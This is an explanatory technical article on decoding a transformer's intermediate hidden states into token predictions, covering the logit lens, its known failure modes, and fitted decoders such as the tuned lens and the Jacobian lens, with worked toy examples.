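# Comparing a transformer's layer-by-layer token predictions with its final output

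## How a transformer arrives at a next-token prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given what comes before. Today's large models do this with a transformer, a neural network that passes its internal state through a stack of layers. The model uses only the state after the last layer to produce its output. But the states after earlier layers have the same format, so one can decode each of them into a provisional prediction, as if the computation had stopped there. Comparing these predictions with the final output shows at which layer a prediction first appears, at which layer it stops changing, and when a late layer changes an earlier prediction.

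This comparison is easy to overinterpret because a decoder can extract information from a layer that the model itself may not use later. Following a single position of a text through the network helps explain how this can happen.

### From token to probabilities

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For the token at each position in the text, the model looks up a vector in the embedding matrix, a table with one vector per vocabulary token. In the largest version of GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 components, and the vector at each position stays that length through every layer.

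Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest as a series of additions. Their subject is the decoder-only transformer, the type to which GPT-2 belongs, in which each position can draw on itself and on earlier positions but never on later ones. Write h(0) for the embedding at some position and h(l) for the hidden state there, the vector that the model holds after l layers. A layer changes this vector twice. Its attention block assigns a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, collects information from their hidden states in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to h(l). Its feed-forward block then works on the current position alone: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each component, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result in turn. In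 symbols:

m = h(l) + Attention_l(h(l))

h(l+1) = m + FeedForward_l(m)

With both additions folded into one term, this becomes the standard update:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F_l(h(l))

The short form omits that F_l also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions through attention. Later positions use the hidden state at this position in the same way. A hidden state can therefore carry information that is useful only for predictions later in the text.

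Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Because the layers only add to it, the last state is the embedding plus everything the L layers have written:

h(L) = h(0) + F_0(h(0)) + F_1(h(1)) + … + F_{L−1}(h(L−1))

An intermediate hidden state is a partial sum of the terms that make up the final one, so it is natural to compare their predictions. But a partial sum may not give a meaningful prediction, because later layers may contribute most of the total or cancel part of what is already there.

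Two more operations turn h(L) into a prediction. The first is the final normalisation. In its classic form, layer normalisation, it subtracts the mean of the vector's components from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Many newer models use a variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. (Most current models also normalise the input of every attention and feed-forward block. That step sits inside F_l and leaves the stream itself a plain sum.) The second operation is multiplication by the unembedding matrix W_U, which yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits:

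z = W_U Norm_f(h(L))

The softmax function makes probabilities of them, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

Suppose the vocabulary had three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 1. Their probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. Doubling all three logits keeps the order the same but raises the first token's probability to 98 per cent. The size of the logits thus sets how confident the distribution is. The final normalisation matters because it removes the overall length of the stream vector before the logits are computed, leaving mostly its direction. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) relies on this when it tracks hidden states by the angle through which each layer turns them.

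Much more recent models have the same basic structure. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, a residual stream of 2,880 components and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Each layer has 128 smaller feed-forward networks instead of a single one, and a router picks four of them for each token. The layer still adds a single vector to the stream, which is the weighted sum of the four outputs. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, but gpt-oss appears to use two, because the card lists 1.16 billion parameters for embedding and unembedding, which matches two matrices of 201,088 by 2,880.

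Some current designs give up the plain sum. DeepSeek (2026) built its V4 models with several parallel residual streams. At each layer, a learned mapping combines the streams into one input of ordinary width, and two other mappings mix the old streams with each other and distribute the layer's output among them. The hidden state at each position therefore consists of several vectors, and anyone decoding it must first choose how to merge them. Attention Residuals, a design by the Kimi Team, departs further from the plain sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) explains that an ordinary stream gives every earlier layer's output the same weight, whereas in this design each layer computes its own weights. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) documents a model that applies a version of this to groups of four transformer blocks. Most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and cannot be applied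 directly to these designs, as Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out for parallel streams in *Ablate and Rescue*.

The meaning of "layer" can vary. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) numbers attention and feed-forward blocks separately, which would give gpt-oss-120b 72 steps instead of 36.

### One position ahead

The vector at position i starts as the embedding of token i and has to end as a prediction of token i+1. Given N tokens, a GPT-style model returns N predictions, for tokens 2 to N+1. Training scores each prediction by the probability it gave to the token that followed. Text generation uses only the last prediction, because the others are for tokens already in the text. Every position is useful for studying layers, so one pass over 100 tokens in a 48-layer model gives 4,800 hidden states to decode.

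Because of this shift, a layer distribution (the set of token probabilities decoded from one layer) should be compared with the final distribution at the same position, not with the input token there. For example, GPT-2 splits the word "autoregressive" into "aut" and "oregressive", so the right prediction at the position of "aut" is "oregressive". If a middle layer decoded to "aut" at that position, it would be repeating the input and would be no closer to the output.

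The training objective scores only the final distribution. It does not reward intermediate states, such as the one after layer 20, for being decodable, so any agreement between a middle layer's prediction and the final output is a by-product of how the model learned to predict the next token.

### The grid of 2020

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist popularized this way of looking at language models in an August 2020 LessWrong forum post, *interpreting GPT*. Nostalgebraist took the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and decoded its intermediate hidden states the same way the model decodes its last one. Nostalgebraist called this the logit lens and tested it on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper.

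The result was a grid with positions along the horizontal axis and layers along the vertical axis. Each cell showed the top-1 (most probable) token at that layer and position, and its colour showed that token's logit. The input tokens ran along the bottom, and the tokens that came next in the abstract ran along the top, with an asterisk wherever the model's final prediction was correct. An outline marked each cell whose top-1 token matched the model's final prediction for that position.

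A typical column began in the early layers with nonsense or a shallow guess of the right part of speech or register, then improved in later layers. It often came close to the final distribution well before the last layer, though some columns skipped a phase. The early guesses were usually wrong but often sensible. After "GPT-3, an", the model's layers predicted "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", they predicted "oreceptor" ("autoreceptor" is a word in neuroscience) before converging on "oregressive". After "model with 175", they predicted "million" and then a comma, where the abstract has "billion".

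Few of the intermediate predictions resembled the input token. In nostalgebraist's first measurements, the distribution after one layer was closer to the final output than to the input, and nostalgebraist concluded that the model discards the input immediately. Commenters objected that the measure, KL divergence, is not symmetric and so is not a true distance. Nostalgebraist then compared each layer's distribution with the input instead and added the results to the post. The jump after the first layer remained but was much smaller, and the input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands in a vocabulary of 50,000. That is far better than chance, so the model evidently keeps some information about the input.

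### Which token counts as the answer

The "175" column shows why a comparison must specify whether a layer's prediction is being checked against the model's final output or the true next token. The model's top-1 output was a comma, but the true next token was "billion". An early layer that had ranked "billion" first would have matched the text but not the model's output.

When a model generates text, the token it actually samples is another candidate for the final output, and it can differ from the top-1 output. Suppose the final distribution gave the comma 40 per cent and "billion" 30 per cent. A model sampling at random from this distribution would write "billion" in about three runs out of ten, although its top-1 output would be the comma every time. The sampled token and the top-1 output are guaranteed to match only if the model always picks its most probable token.

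Studies compare a layer's predictions with different targets, so their figures are not interchangeable. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses text that the model itself produced, but its target is the last layer's top-1 token. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses the token finally generated at each position, a natural choice because it studies diffusion language models, which fill in a text over repeated denoising steps. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) feeds models passages from Wikipedia and counts how often a layer's top-1 token differs from the final prediction, regardless of which word came next in the passage. Its factual recall tests include only cases that the model answers correctly, so the final prediction and the correct answer are the same token.

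To study how a prediction forms, it is better to compare each layer's prediction with the model's own output than with the true token. This comparison measures how close the computation has come to what the model will predict, including its mistakes. Agreement with the true token measures how well a layer would predict if the network ended there. The model's final distribution is a better reference than a sampled token because it does not depend on chance.

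### What became of the post

*Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024) describes the post as the first attempt to interpret a GPT-like model from the inside. That may give the post too much credit, since a commenter pointed out that a paper on BERT, an older transformer that fills in masked words, had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier. The post's format has lasted, and *PatchLens* (2026) describes a heatmap of layers against positions as the conventional way to present such results.

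The post is now limited evidence because it covers one family of models and a handful of passages that its writer picked, and it includes no experiment that changes a hidden state to see whether the output changes too. Nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method shows only some of what is in a hidden state. In later work, Gupta and colleagues use a decoder trained for each layer and find that the earliest guesses are mostly very common tokens and that later layers replace most of them. The post's decoding step also proved less reliable than it had seemed with GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) applied it to BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where it failed to produce plausible predictions.

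## Decoding a layer with the model's own output head

The logit lens requires no training and leaves the model unchanged. One runs the model once on a text and stores the hidden state at every position after every layer. Each stored vector then goes through the final normalisation, the unembedding matrix and softmax, steps that the model itself applies only after the last layer. For the hidden state h(l) after l layers, the layer distribution is

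p_l = softmax(W_U Norm_f(h(l)))

The model's final distribution at the same position has almost the same form:

p = softmax(W_U Norm_f(h(l) + F_l(h(l)) + … + F_{L−1}(h(L−1))))

The hidden state at layer l differs from the final one only by the sum of updates from the remaining layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* therefore defines the logit lens as the model's own output formula with those updates set to zero. This gives an exact meaning to stopping the computation at layer l. A weakness of the logit lens is that the remaining layers may typically add a sum far from zero.

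After the last layer no updates remain, so the lens must reproduce the model's actual output, which provides a useful test of the code. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, runs this test on every prompt. The test involves only the last layer, so passing it does not show that the readings from earlier layers are meaningful.

### A toy example

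As an example, suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of three tokens. The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, −1) for "the". The final normalisation is RMSNorm without a learned scale.

Before the last layer, the hidden state is (1, 2). Its root mean square is √((1 + 4)/2), or about 1.58, and dividing by this gives the normalised vector (0.63, 1.26). Multiplying this vector by each row gives logits of 0.63 for "cat", 1.26 for "dog" and −1.90 for "the". After softmax, "dog" has the highest probability, about 0.64, and "cat" has 0.34.

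The last layer adds (2, −1), which makes the final state (3, 1). This normalises to (1.34, 0.45), and the logits become 1.34, 0.45 and −1.79. "Cat" now has the highest probability, about 0.69, and "dog" has 0.28.

The model's last layer receives the vector (1, 2) and adds (2, −1) to it. The model never computes a distribution from (1, 2). The 0.64 for "dog" exists only because someone decoded that vector, so saying that the last layer overturned a prediction of "dog" is misleading.

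### Normalising once, with the right scale

Without the normalisation, the toy model would give "dog" 0.73 before the update and "cat" 0.88 after it. The tokens keep the same order, because dividing a vector by a positive number cannot reorder its logits, but the probabilities are wrong. The error grows with the length of the vector. The states (1, 2) and (10, 20) point in the same direction and normalise to the same vector, yet without normalisation the longer one would give "dog" more than 0.999. In a real model, the stream tends to grow longer with depth, so unnormalised predictions would appear more confident in later layers for that reason alone.

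Real normalisation layers have a learned scale, and leaving it out can change the top-1 token. Suppose the toy model's scale doubled the first component and halved the second. The state (1, 2) would then normalise to (1.26, 0.63), and "cat" would be the top-1 token before the last layer as well.

Published formulas differ on whether they include the final normalisation. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025), a software tool that extends the method to newer models, includes it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, leaves it out and writes the logits as W_U h(l). That works as shorthand, but code that followed it literally would fail the last-layer test.

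The opposite mistake is to normalise twice. Some software returns the last hidden state with the final normalisation already applied, so a script that normalises every stored state will apply the learned scale to that one a second time. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) avoids this by normalising only vectors that have not just come out of a normalisation layer. It still matters which normalisation layer a vector came from, because each attention and feed-forward block normalises its input with its own learned scale, which need not match the scale applied before the unembedding.

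A mistake of this kind may explain an odd result in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026). On geography prompts, the logit lens scored 0.002 at the final layer of a Qwen model, while a trained decoder scored 0.576. The paper reports a similar anomaly in Gemma-2-2B that persisted with a trained decoder, and suggests that Gemma's final layer has a different representation structure. But at the final layer the logit lens is the model's own output head, so a score near zero points to a problem with how the state was stored or normalised, unless the score measures something other than the model's output.

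### Where in the layer to read

Each layer adds to the residual stream twice, so the natural places to read it are before attention, between attention and the feed-forward block, and after the feed-forward block. The last is the same as the reading before attention in the next layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* reads the stream before each block, which separates the effect of attention from that of the feed-forward block.

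The extra reading can show which block within a layer changed the prediction, which a reading taken only after the whole layer cannot. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, traced GPT-2 on the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". The probability of "Tokyo" rose from below 1 per cent at the input of one attention block to 25 per cent at its output.

One can also decode only what a block adds to the stream. Two of the four points that *LogitLens4LLMs* records are such additions, the output of attention and the output of the feed-forward block. These readings need more care because normalisation removes the size of the addition. Decoded alone, the toy updates (2, −1) and (0.02, −0.01) both give "cat" a probability of 0.77, but adding the second to (1, 2) would leave "dog" in the lead with almost the same probability as before.

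Katz and Belinkov gave the smallest GPT-2 the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". When they decoded the output of layer 10's attention block on its own, the top token was "John", and "Mary" had a probability of only about 2 per cent. After the model added that output to the residual stream, decoding the sum gave "Mary" a probability of almost 93 per cent. Decoding an update on its own is therefore not enough to work out what it contributes to a prediction.

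The vector must also be in the same space as the stream. Inside an attention block, each head collects value vectors from the current and earlier positions, and an output matrix then maps the result into the stream. Katz and Belinkov decoded these vectors before and after the output matrix, using 100 factual prompts that GPT-2 medium answers correctly, and counted how many of the top 50 tokens each vector shared with the final output. The vectors showed no relation to the final output before the matrix, but after it the overlap rose with depth, except for a drop in the last layers.

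### Tied embeddings and post-norm models

*interpreting GPT* presents GPT-2's shared embedding and unembedding matrix as a dictionary for translating between vectors and tokens anywhere in the network. One can also apply the procedure to a model with separate matrices by decoding with the unembedding matrix.

Tying the two matrices mainly affects how to interpret the first few layers. In a tied model, a token's embedding decodes to something close to that token. If the toy model were tied, the input "dog" would enter the stream as (0, 1) and decode to "dog" with a probability of 0.77 before any layer had run. An early layer that decodes to the input token may therefore just be passing the embedding along. With separate matrices, the embedding may not decode to its own token.

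The position of the normalisations matters more. The lens suits pre-norm models, which normalise only the inputs of their blocks. Post-norm models normalise the residual stream after each addition, so the final state is no longer the earlier state plus updates. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* leaves OPT-350M out of its evaluation because that model is post-norm.

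*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adapts the method to a post-norm network, the chess program Leela. The adapted method sets the outputs of all later blocks to zero but keeps the later normalisations, without their learned biases, so the intermediate state still passes through every rescaling before the output. Because Leela chooses a move from all 64 squares together, the paper decodes the 64 vectors jointly into a distribution over moves. Some newer language models normalise each block's output just before adding it to the residual stream. This does not rescale the sum itself, so the ordinary lens applies.

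### Why the method can work

Training does not reward intermediate states for being decodable, but *interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why they might be.

The residual connection is one reason the encoding tends to stay similar from layer to layer. A layer computes h + F(h), so it leaves the vector h unchanged when F(h) is zero. Changing how the whole vector is encoded would require a large F(h), which training favors only if the change is useful.

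The other is weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights during training. This favours many small changes over one large change. If the size of a change is proportional to the weights that produce it, the penalty is proportional to c² for a change of size c made in a single layer, and to n(c/n)², or c²/n, for the same change spread evenly over n layers. A model trained this way should therefore transform its input into its output gradually and keep roughly the same encoding throughout.

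*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports some experimental support for this in an appendix. The experiment bypassed one layer at a time in the 32-layer model Pythia 6.9B, passing the hidden state through unchanged. Bypassing the first layer seriously damaged the model's predictions, but bypassing any other layer made them almost imperceptibly worse. If layer 15, for example, had completely changed the encoding, bypassing it would have given layer 16 a vector in the wrong format, and the predictions should have become much worse.

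The same appendix compares each layer's update with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would increase the prediction error fastest. At every layer, the update pointed at least slightly away from the gradient in at least 95 per cent of cases. The cosine similarities never exceeded 0.05 in size, though random vectors of that length would produce far smaller values. Layers seem to improve the prediction step by step, but most of each update does something else.

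### Why it need not work

*interpreting GPT* also explains why none of this is guaranteed. A model could compute exactly the same function as GPT-2 but rotate the hidden state at each layer before doing anything else. The rotation would destroy no information, and later layers could account for it, but the unembedding matrix would be useless on the intermediate states.

In the toy model, the earlier layers could store the hidden state rotated by 180 degrees, as (−1, −2) instead of (1, 2), and the last layer could compensate by adding (4, 3) instead of (2, −1). The final state would still be (3, 1) and the model would still give "cat" a probability of 0.69, so no test of its outputs could distinguish the two versions. But before the last layer, the logit lens would give "the" a probability of 0.89, whereas in the original version it gave "dog" 0.64.

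A layer with a nonsensical reading may therefore still contain information about the next token, in a form that the output head cannot decode. Barez and colleagues stress that a plausible reading does not show that the model uses the token.

The rotated layer needs a larger update than the original, which weight decay discourages but does not prevent. Thirty layers that each turned the encoding by 3 degrees would turn it by 90 degrees in total, yet removing any one of them would have little effect. The bypass experiment therefore rules out sudden changes in encoding after the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, but not slow drift.

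### The failures of 2023

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that the lens did badly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. With BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-1 token was often the input token in more than half the layers. That seldom happened in nostalgebraist's GPT-2 grids, so the basic pattern of a grid differs between models.

A subtler problem is bias, meaning that the lens favors certain tokens regardless of context. To measure it, the paper averaged each layer's distribution over all positions in a large body of text and compared the result with the average final distribution. Averaging removes the effect of individual contexts, so the two averages should match if the lens is unbiased. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between them, which is zero when two distributions are equal, was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. At 4 bits, the lens gives the tokens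 the model typically predicts about a sixteenth of the probability they should have on average. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

With a bias this large, a token's rising probability can be weak evidence of how the model processed a particular passage. If the lens always gives a token too little weight in the middle layers, that token will gain probability towards the end of the network in almost any text.

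The paper traces the problem to two features of hidden states. The first is a small number of outlier dimensions, components that vary far more than the rest and are unevenly distributed over the layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4. The toy model shows how they could distort an intermediate prediction. If the state (1, 2) gains a third component of 20 that the unembedding ignores, the root mean square rises from 1.58 to 11.6, so the other two components are smaller after normalization. The probability of "dog" then falls from 0.64 to 0.39, although nothing about "dog" or "cat" has changed. If a later layer cancels the outlier before the output, only the intermediate prediction is affected.

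The second is representational drift. A layer's covariance matrix records how the components of its hidden states vary together over many tokens. These matrices become less similar as layers get further apart, even after the outlier dimensions are removed, and they often change sharply at the final layer. The lens's basic assumption, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states, is that a concept in an intermediate layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output. Drift undermines this assumption, but it does not prove on its own that the direction for "dog" has moved, because covariance would also change if the layers represented different things.

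Drift also helps explain the odd words in the lowest rows of many grids, such as "Garland" in *interpreting GPT*. Gupta and colleagues found that tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominate the logit lens's early top-1 predictions. They attribute this to the size of that group. It contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a decoder that picks more or less arbitrarily will usually pick one of them. Their trained decoder gave mostly very common tokens for the same layers, so claims about what early layers predict depend heavily on the decoder.

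### Keeping the last layer

Nostalgebraist ran into the GPT-Neo problem in 2021 and proposed a variant that keeps the model's last layer in the decoder:

p_l = softmax(W_U Norm_f(h(l) + F_{L−1}(h(l))))

In this variant, the intermediate state skips the layers in between but still goes through the last one before normalisation and unembedding. This should help if much of the stream's conversion into a form the unembedding can use happens in the last layer, as the sharp change in covariance there suggests. A note added to *interpreting GPT* reports that the variant "dramatically helps with interpreting some models".

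*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* describes decoding with the model's own output head as only partly successful. When GPT-Neo-2.7B was given a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, this method gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

The variant also makes the results harder to compare. The last layer performs its own computation, including attention to other positions, so the decoded prediction partly reflects that computation and not just the content of layer l. When l = L−1, the formula is identical to the complete model, so agreement with the final output is perfect one layer early, regardless of what the model has learned. Training a separate correction for each layer avoids using the last layer's computation, but it requires fitting a decoder.

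### Results on recent open-weight models

The lens works unevenly on current models. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) applied it to two models that take speech as input and measured how often a layer's top three tokens included the top token of the final output. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was 40 per cent in the middle layers and climbed towards 100 per cent from layer 21 onward. For Kimi-Audio, it was zero until layer 19, rose sharply at layer 21 and then quickly approached 100 per cent. The rates would have been lower if only each layer's top token had counted.

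*Semantic Gravity Wells* found a similarly late rise in a 28-layer model. The probability of the word the model was supposed to avoid stayed near zero through layer 21 and began to differ between prompts only at layer 22. The paper concludes that the model has not yet settled on any token in the earlier layers. The lens alone cannot establish this, because a word stored in a form the output head cannot decode would also have a probability near zero.

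*Senses Wide Shut* (2026) found this problem in some models that combine text, images and sound. The lens gave readable signals for Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni, OLA and Qwen2.5-Omni, with scores above 0.6 on ordinary questions and much lower scores on misleading ones. For Baichuan-Omni-1.5, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and OmniVinci, the signal for the correct answer was close to zero at every layer. Yet linear classifiers trained on the hidden states of those three models detected the misleading signal with 83 to 99 per cent accuracy. The classifiers and the lens do not measure quite the same thing, but the result shows that the lens can give almost no signal even when the hidden states contain plenty of accessible information. The paper therefore bases its claims about what the models represent on the classifiers.

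Even where the lens works, how much it misses varies. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) looked at questions that Qwen3 base models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, had answered wrongly. The logit lens recovered most of what a trained decoder did, finding the correct answer in the hidden states in 26.8 to 33.4 per cent of these failures, compared with 33.6 to 40.7 per cent for the decoder.

The gap was wider in *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), which tested knowledge of syntax. The base version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.573 on its actual answers, 0.688 when read through its output head and 0.812 with a trained classifier, so the output head recovered only about half of the classifier's gain over the actual answers. In Gemma-4 E4B, the output head and the classifier both scored 0.604. These matching scores are weak evidence that the output head works well, because the classifier did much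 worse than on Llama and there was less for either method to find.

Studies that rely on the lens take different precautions. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which examines how models choose between writing systems, uses only the last ten layers because earlier readings can be poorly calibrated. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that predictions for rare tokens settle later than those for common ones, by 0.4 layers in the smallest of five Pythia models and by 7 layers in Pythia-1.4b. When it repeated this main comparison with trained decoders, the delay remained in all five models, at 0.73 to 1.25 times its original size. A comparison between two groups of tokens can still hold if decoder errors affect both groups alike, but those errors can distort estimates of the exact layer at which a prediction settles.

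*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) made the same substitution on 100 yes-or-no questions and also found little effect on its results, but it trained its decoders with only one random seed and checked only some layers.

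## Fitting a decoder for each layer

The logit lens applies the same output head at every layer, so it fails when an earlier layer encodes tokens differently from the final layer. A fitted decoder leaves the model unchanged but learns a separate correction for each layer, which it applies to the hidden state before the output head. The tuned lens learns the correction that brings a layer's distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution. The Jacobian lens instead uses the average effect of a small change in the hidden state on the model's final-layer states. The two can give different tokens for the same vector, so the result of a comparison with the final output depends partly on the decoder.

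### From a constant to an affine map

If the remaining layers add a large vector on average, that average is a better guess for their updates than the zero that the logit lens assumes. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* therefore starts by adding a learned constant b_l to the hidden state:

softmax(W_U Norm_f(h(l) + b_l))

In the toy model from the previous section, the last layer turned (1, 2) into (3, 1) by adding (2, −1). Suppose it adds the same vector to every hidden state. With b set to (2, −1), the decoder would reproduce the model's output exactly and give "cat" a probability of 0.69, whereas the logit lens gave "dog" 0.64.

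A constant cannot correct a change of encoding, so the paper also multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix A_l. This gives the tuned lens:

q_l = softmax(W_U Norm_f(A_l h(l) + b_l))

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. The rotated version of the toy model stored (1, 2) as (−1, −2). A matrix that reverses both signs recovers (1, 2), and adding (2, −1) gives (3, 1) and "cat", as before.

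The tuned lens keeps the model's own unembedding, so each layer's correction has fairly few parameters. For the largest GPT-2, A_l has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or 2.56 million, while each layer's new unembedding would have about 80 million. In the paper's experiments, training a new unembedding took considerably more steps and a larger batch, and often still gave worse predictions.

### Training against the final distribution

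For each layer, training looks for the A_l and b_l that minimise the KL divergence between the final distribution p and the layer distribution q_l, averaged over many positions:

KL(p ‖ q_l) = Σ_v p(v) log(p(v) / q_l(v))

This formula does not include the true next token. After "model with 175", training would therefore push the decoder towards the comma that GPT-2 predicts rather than the true "billion". A decoder trained on the true tokens could learn to predict the text better than the model does, and its readings would then partly reflect what the decoder had learned itself. Training on the model's output does not reward the decoder for outperforming the model.

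Every A_l starts as the identity matrix, so before training the tuned lens is essentially the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of 2^18 (262,144) tokens each, or about 65.5 million tokens in total. Where possible, the text comes from the validation set of the model's pretraining data, with a separate part kept for evaluation. Fitting all the layers of a model takes less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs.

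The paper evaluates the tuned lens by perplexity, which measures how well a distribution predicts the true next token. A perplexity of 20 means the prediction is as uncertain as an even choice among 20 tokens. On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its results varied less between independently trained models. On BLOOM 560M, it also did better when both decoders kept the model's last layer, so training improves the predictions beyond what nostalgebraist's variant achieves.

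The tuned lens was also much less biased towards particular tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it removed most of the gap between the logit lens's average distribution and the model's. This is partly expected, because the learned constant can raise or lower a token's probability in every context at once.

### Reusing a tuned lens

A correction fitted to one layer usually works on nearby layers with a modest loss. In Pythia 12B, the loss was smaller between layers with similar covariance matrices (Spearman correlation −0.78). This supports the idea that the encoding changes gradually with depth. The loss was larger when a correction was moved from a layer with outlier dimensions to one without them than when it was moved the other way.

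The same paper tested whether a lens still works after its model is fine-tuned, using LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. The transferred lens kept the A_l and b_l fitted on LLaMA but used Vicuna's unembedding. On RedPajama, an open replication of LLaMA's training data, the transferred lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna. On a dataset of chat conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

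The paper concludes that fine-tuning barely changes the representations that the tuned lens uses. That conclusion rests on one pair of models from 2023, and more extensive post-training could change them more. Anyone who reuses a lens on a fine-tuned model can check this by measuring the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's output, which requires no labels.

### Linear shortcuts

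*Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar method at about the same time. It uses a linear transformation to approximate the final hidden state from an intermediate one, skipping the layers in between. This gave more accurate predictions than decoding the intermediate state directly. With this method, GPT-2 and BERT often predicted the final output in early layers.

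*Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) shrinks the shortcut by replacing the full matrix with two narrow ones. The first compresses the hidden state to 1 per cent of its width, and the second expands it again. For a width of 1,600, the two matrices have 51,200 parameters in total, compared with 2.56 million for a full matrix. The paper fits both narrow matrices by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and actual hidden states.

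Squared error counts errors in every component of the vector, including those that hardly affect the output, while the KL divergence used to train the tuned lens penalises only errors that change the output probabilities. In the toy model, predicting (1, 2) instead of (3, 1) gives a squared error of 5 and changes the top token from "cat" to "dog". An error of 3 in an extra component that the unembedding ignores gives a larger squared error, 9, but does not change the order of the tokens.

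### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a decoder that uses the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, instead of learning from the model's output distribution. Each entry in the matrix is the rate at which one component of a final hidden state changes when one component of an earlier hidden state changes slightly. They tested the decoder mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

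A change at position t can affect the final state at t and, through attention, at every later position. Write h_t(l) for the hidden state at position t after l layers. The Jacobian lens averages the derivatives over prompts, source positions t and target positions t′ that are equal to or later than t:

J_l = E[∂h_t′(L) / ∂h_t(l)], with t′ ≥ t

It then decodes a hidden state as

softmax(W_U Norm_f(J_l h(l)))

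If J_l is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. At a single position, the Jacobian would be exactly the identity if the later updates did not respond to changes in the hidden state, even if those updates were large.

In the toy model, if the last layer adds (2, −1) to every state, the Jacobian is the identity and the Jacobian lens gives "dog" 0.64, as the logit lens did. In the rotated version, the last layer adds F(h) = −2h + (2, −1) to the state h, which turns (−1, −2) into (3, 1). The Jacobian is then minus the identity, so the Jacobian lens recovers (1, 2) and again gives "dog" 0.64. The tuned lens gives "cat" 0.69 in both versions. The Jacobian lens corrects the change of encoding but leaves out the constant that the last layer adds, while the tuned lens accounts for both.

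To fit the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues average across 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, each prompt requires one forward pass and one backward pass for each component of the residual stream. gpt-oss-120b has 2,880 components, so 1,000 prompts would require 2.88 million backward passes, although software can run many of them together. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a Jacobian lens fitted on ten prompts recovered intermediate concepts better than the logit lens and the tuned lens did, and more prompts brought only modest gains.

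Some users can skip this fitting because precomputed matrices are available for several open models. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses such matrices to track signs of uncertainty in a model's reasoning, and computes new ones only where none exist.

Implementations differ in ways that can affect a comparison. The reference code skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, whose hidden states have unusual statistics. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues use the penultimate layer as the target instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes added noise. A lens with that target does not correct for changes the last layer makes to the encoding.

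### Present and later tokens

The Jacobian lens's average includes effects on later positions, so a token can rank highly because the hidden state makes it more likely further on in the text. The top token is therefore not a forecast of the next token. For this reason, *Silent Alarm* (2026), which compares how models recognise dangerous requests, interprets the distribution as content that the model could put into words later.

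*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, illustrates this with "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model already retrieves "basketball" and other facts about him, although the next word is "plays". A decoder that predicted the next token perfectly would give "plays" there, so it would not show that the model had retrieved the sport.

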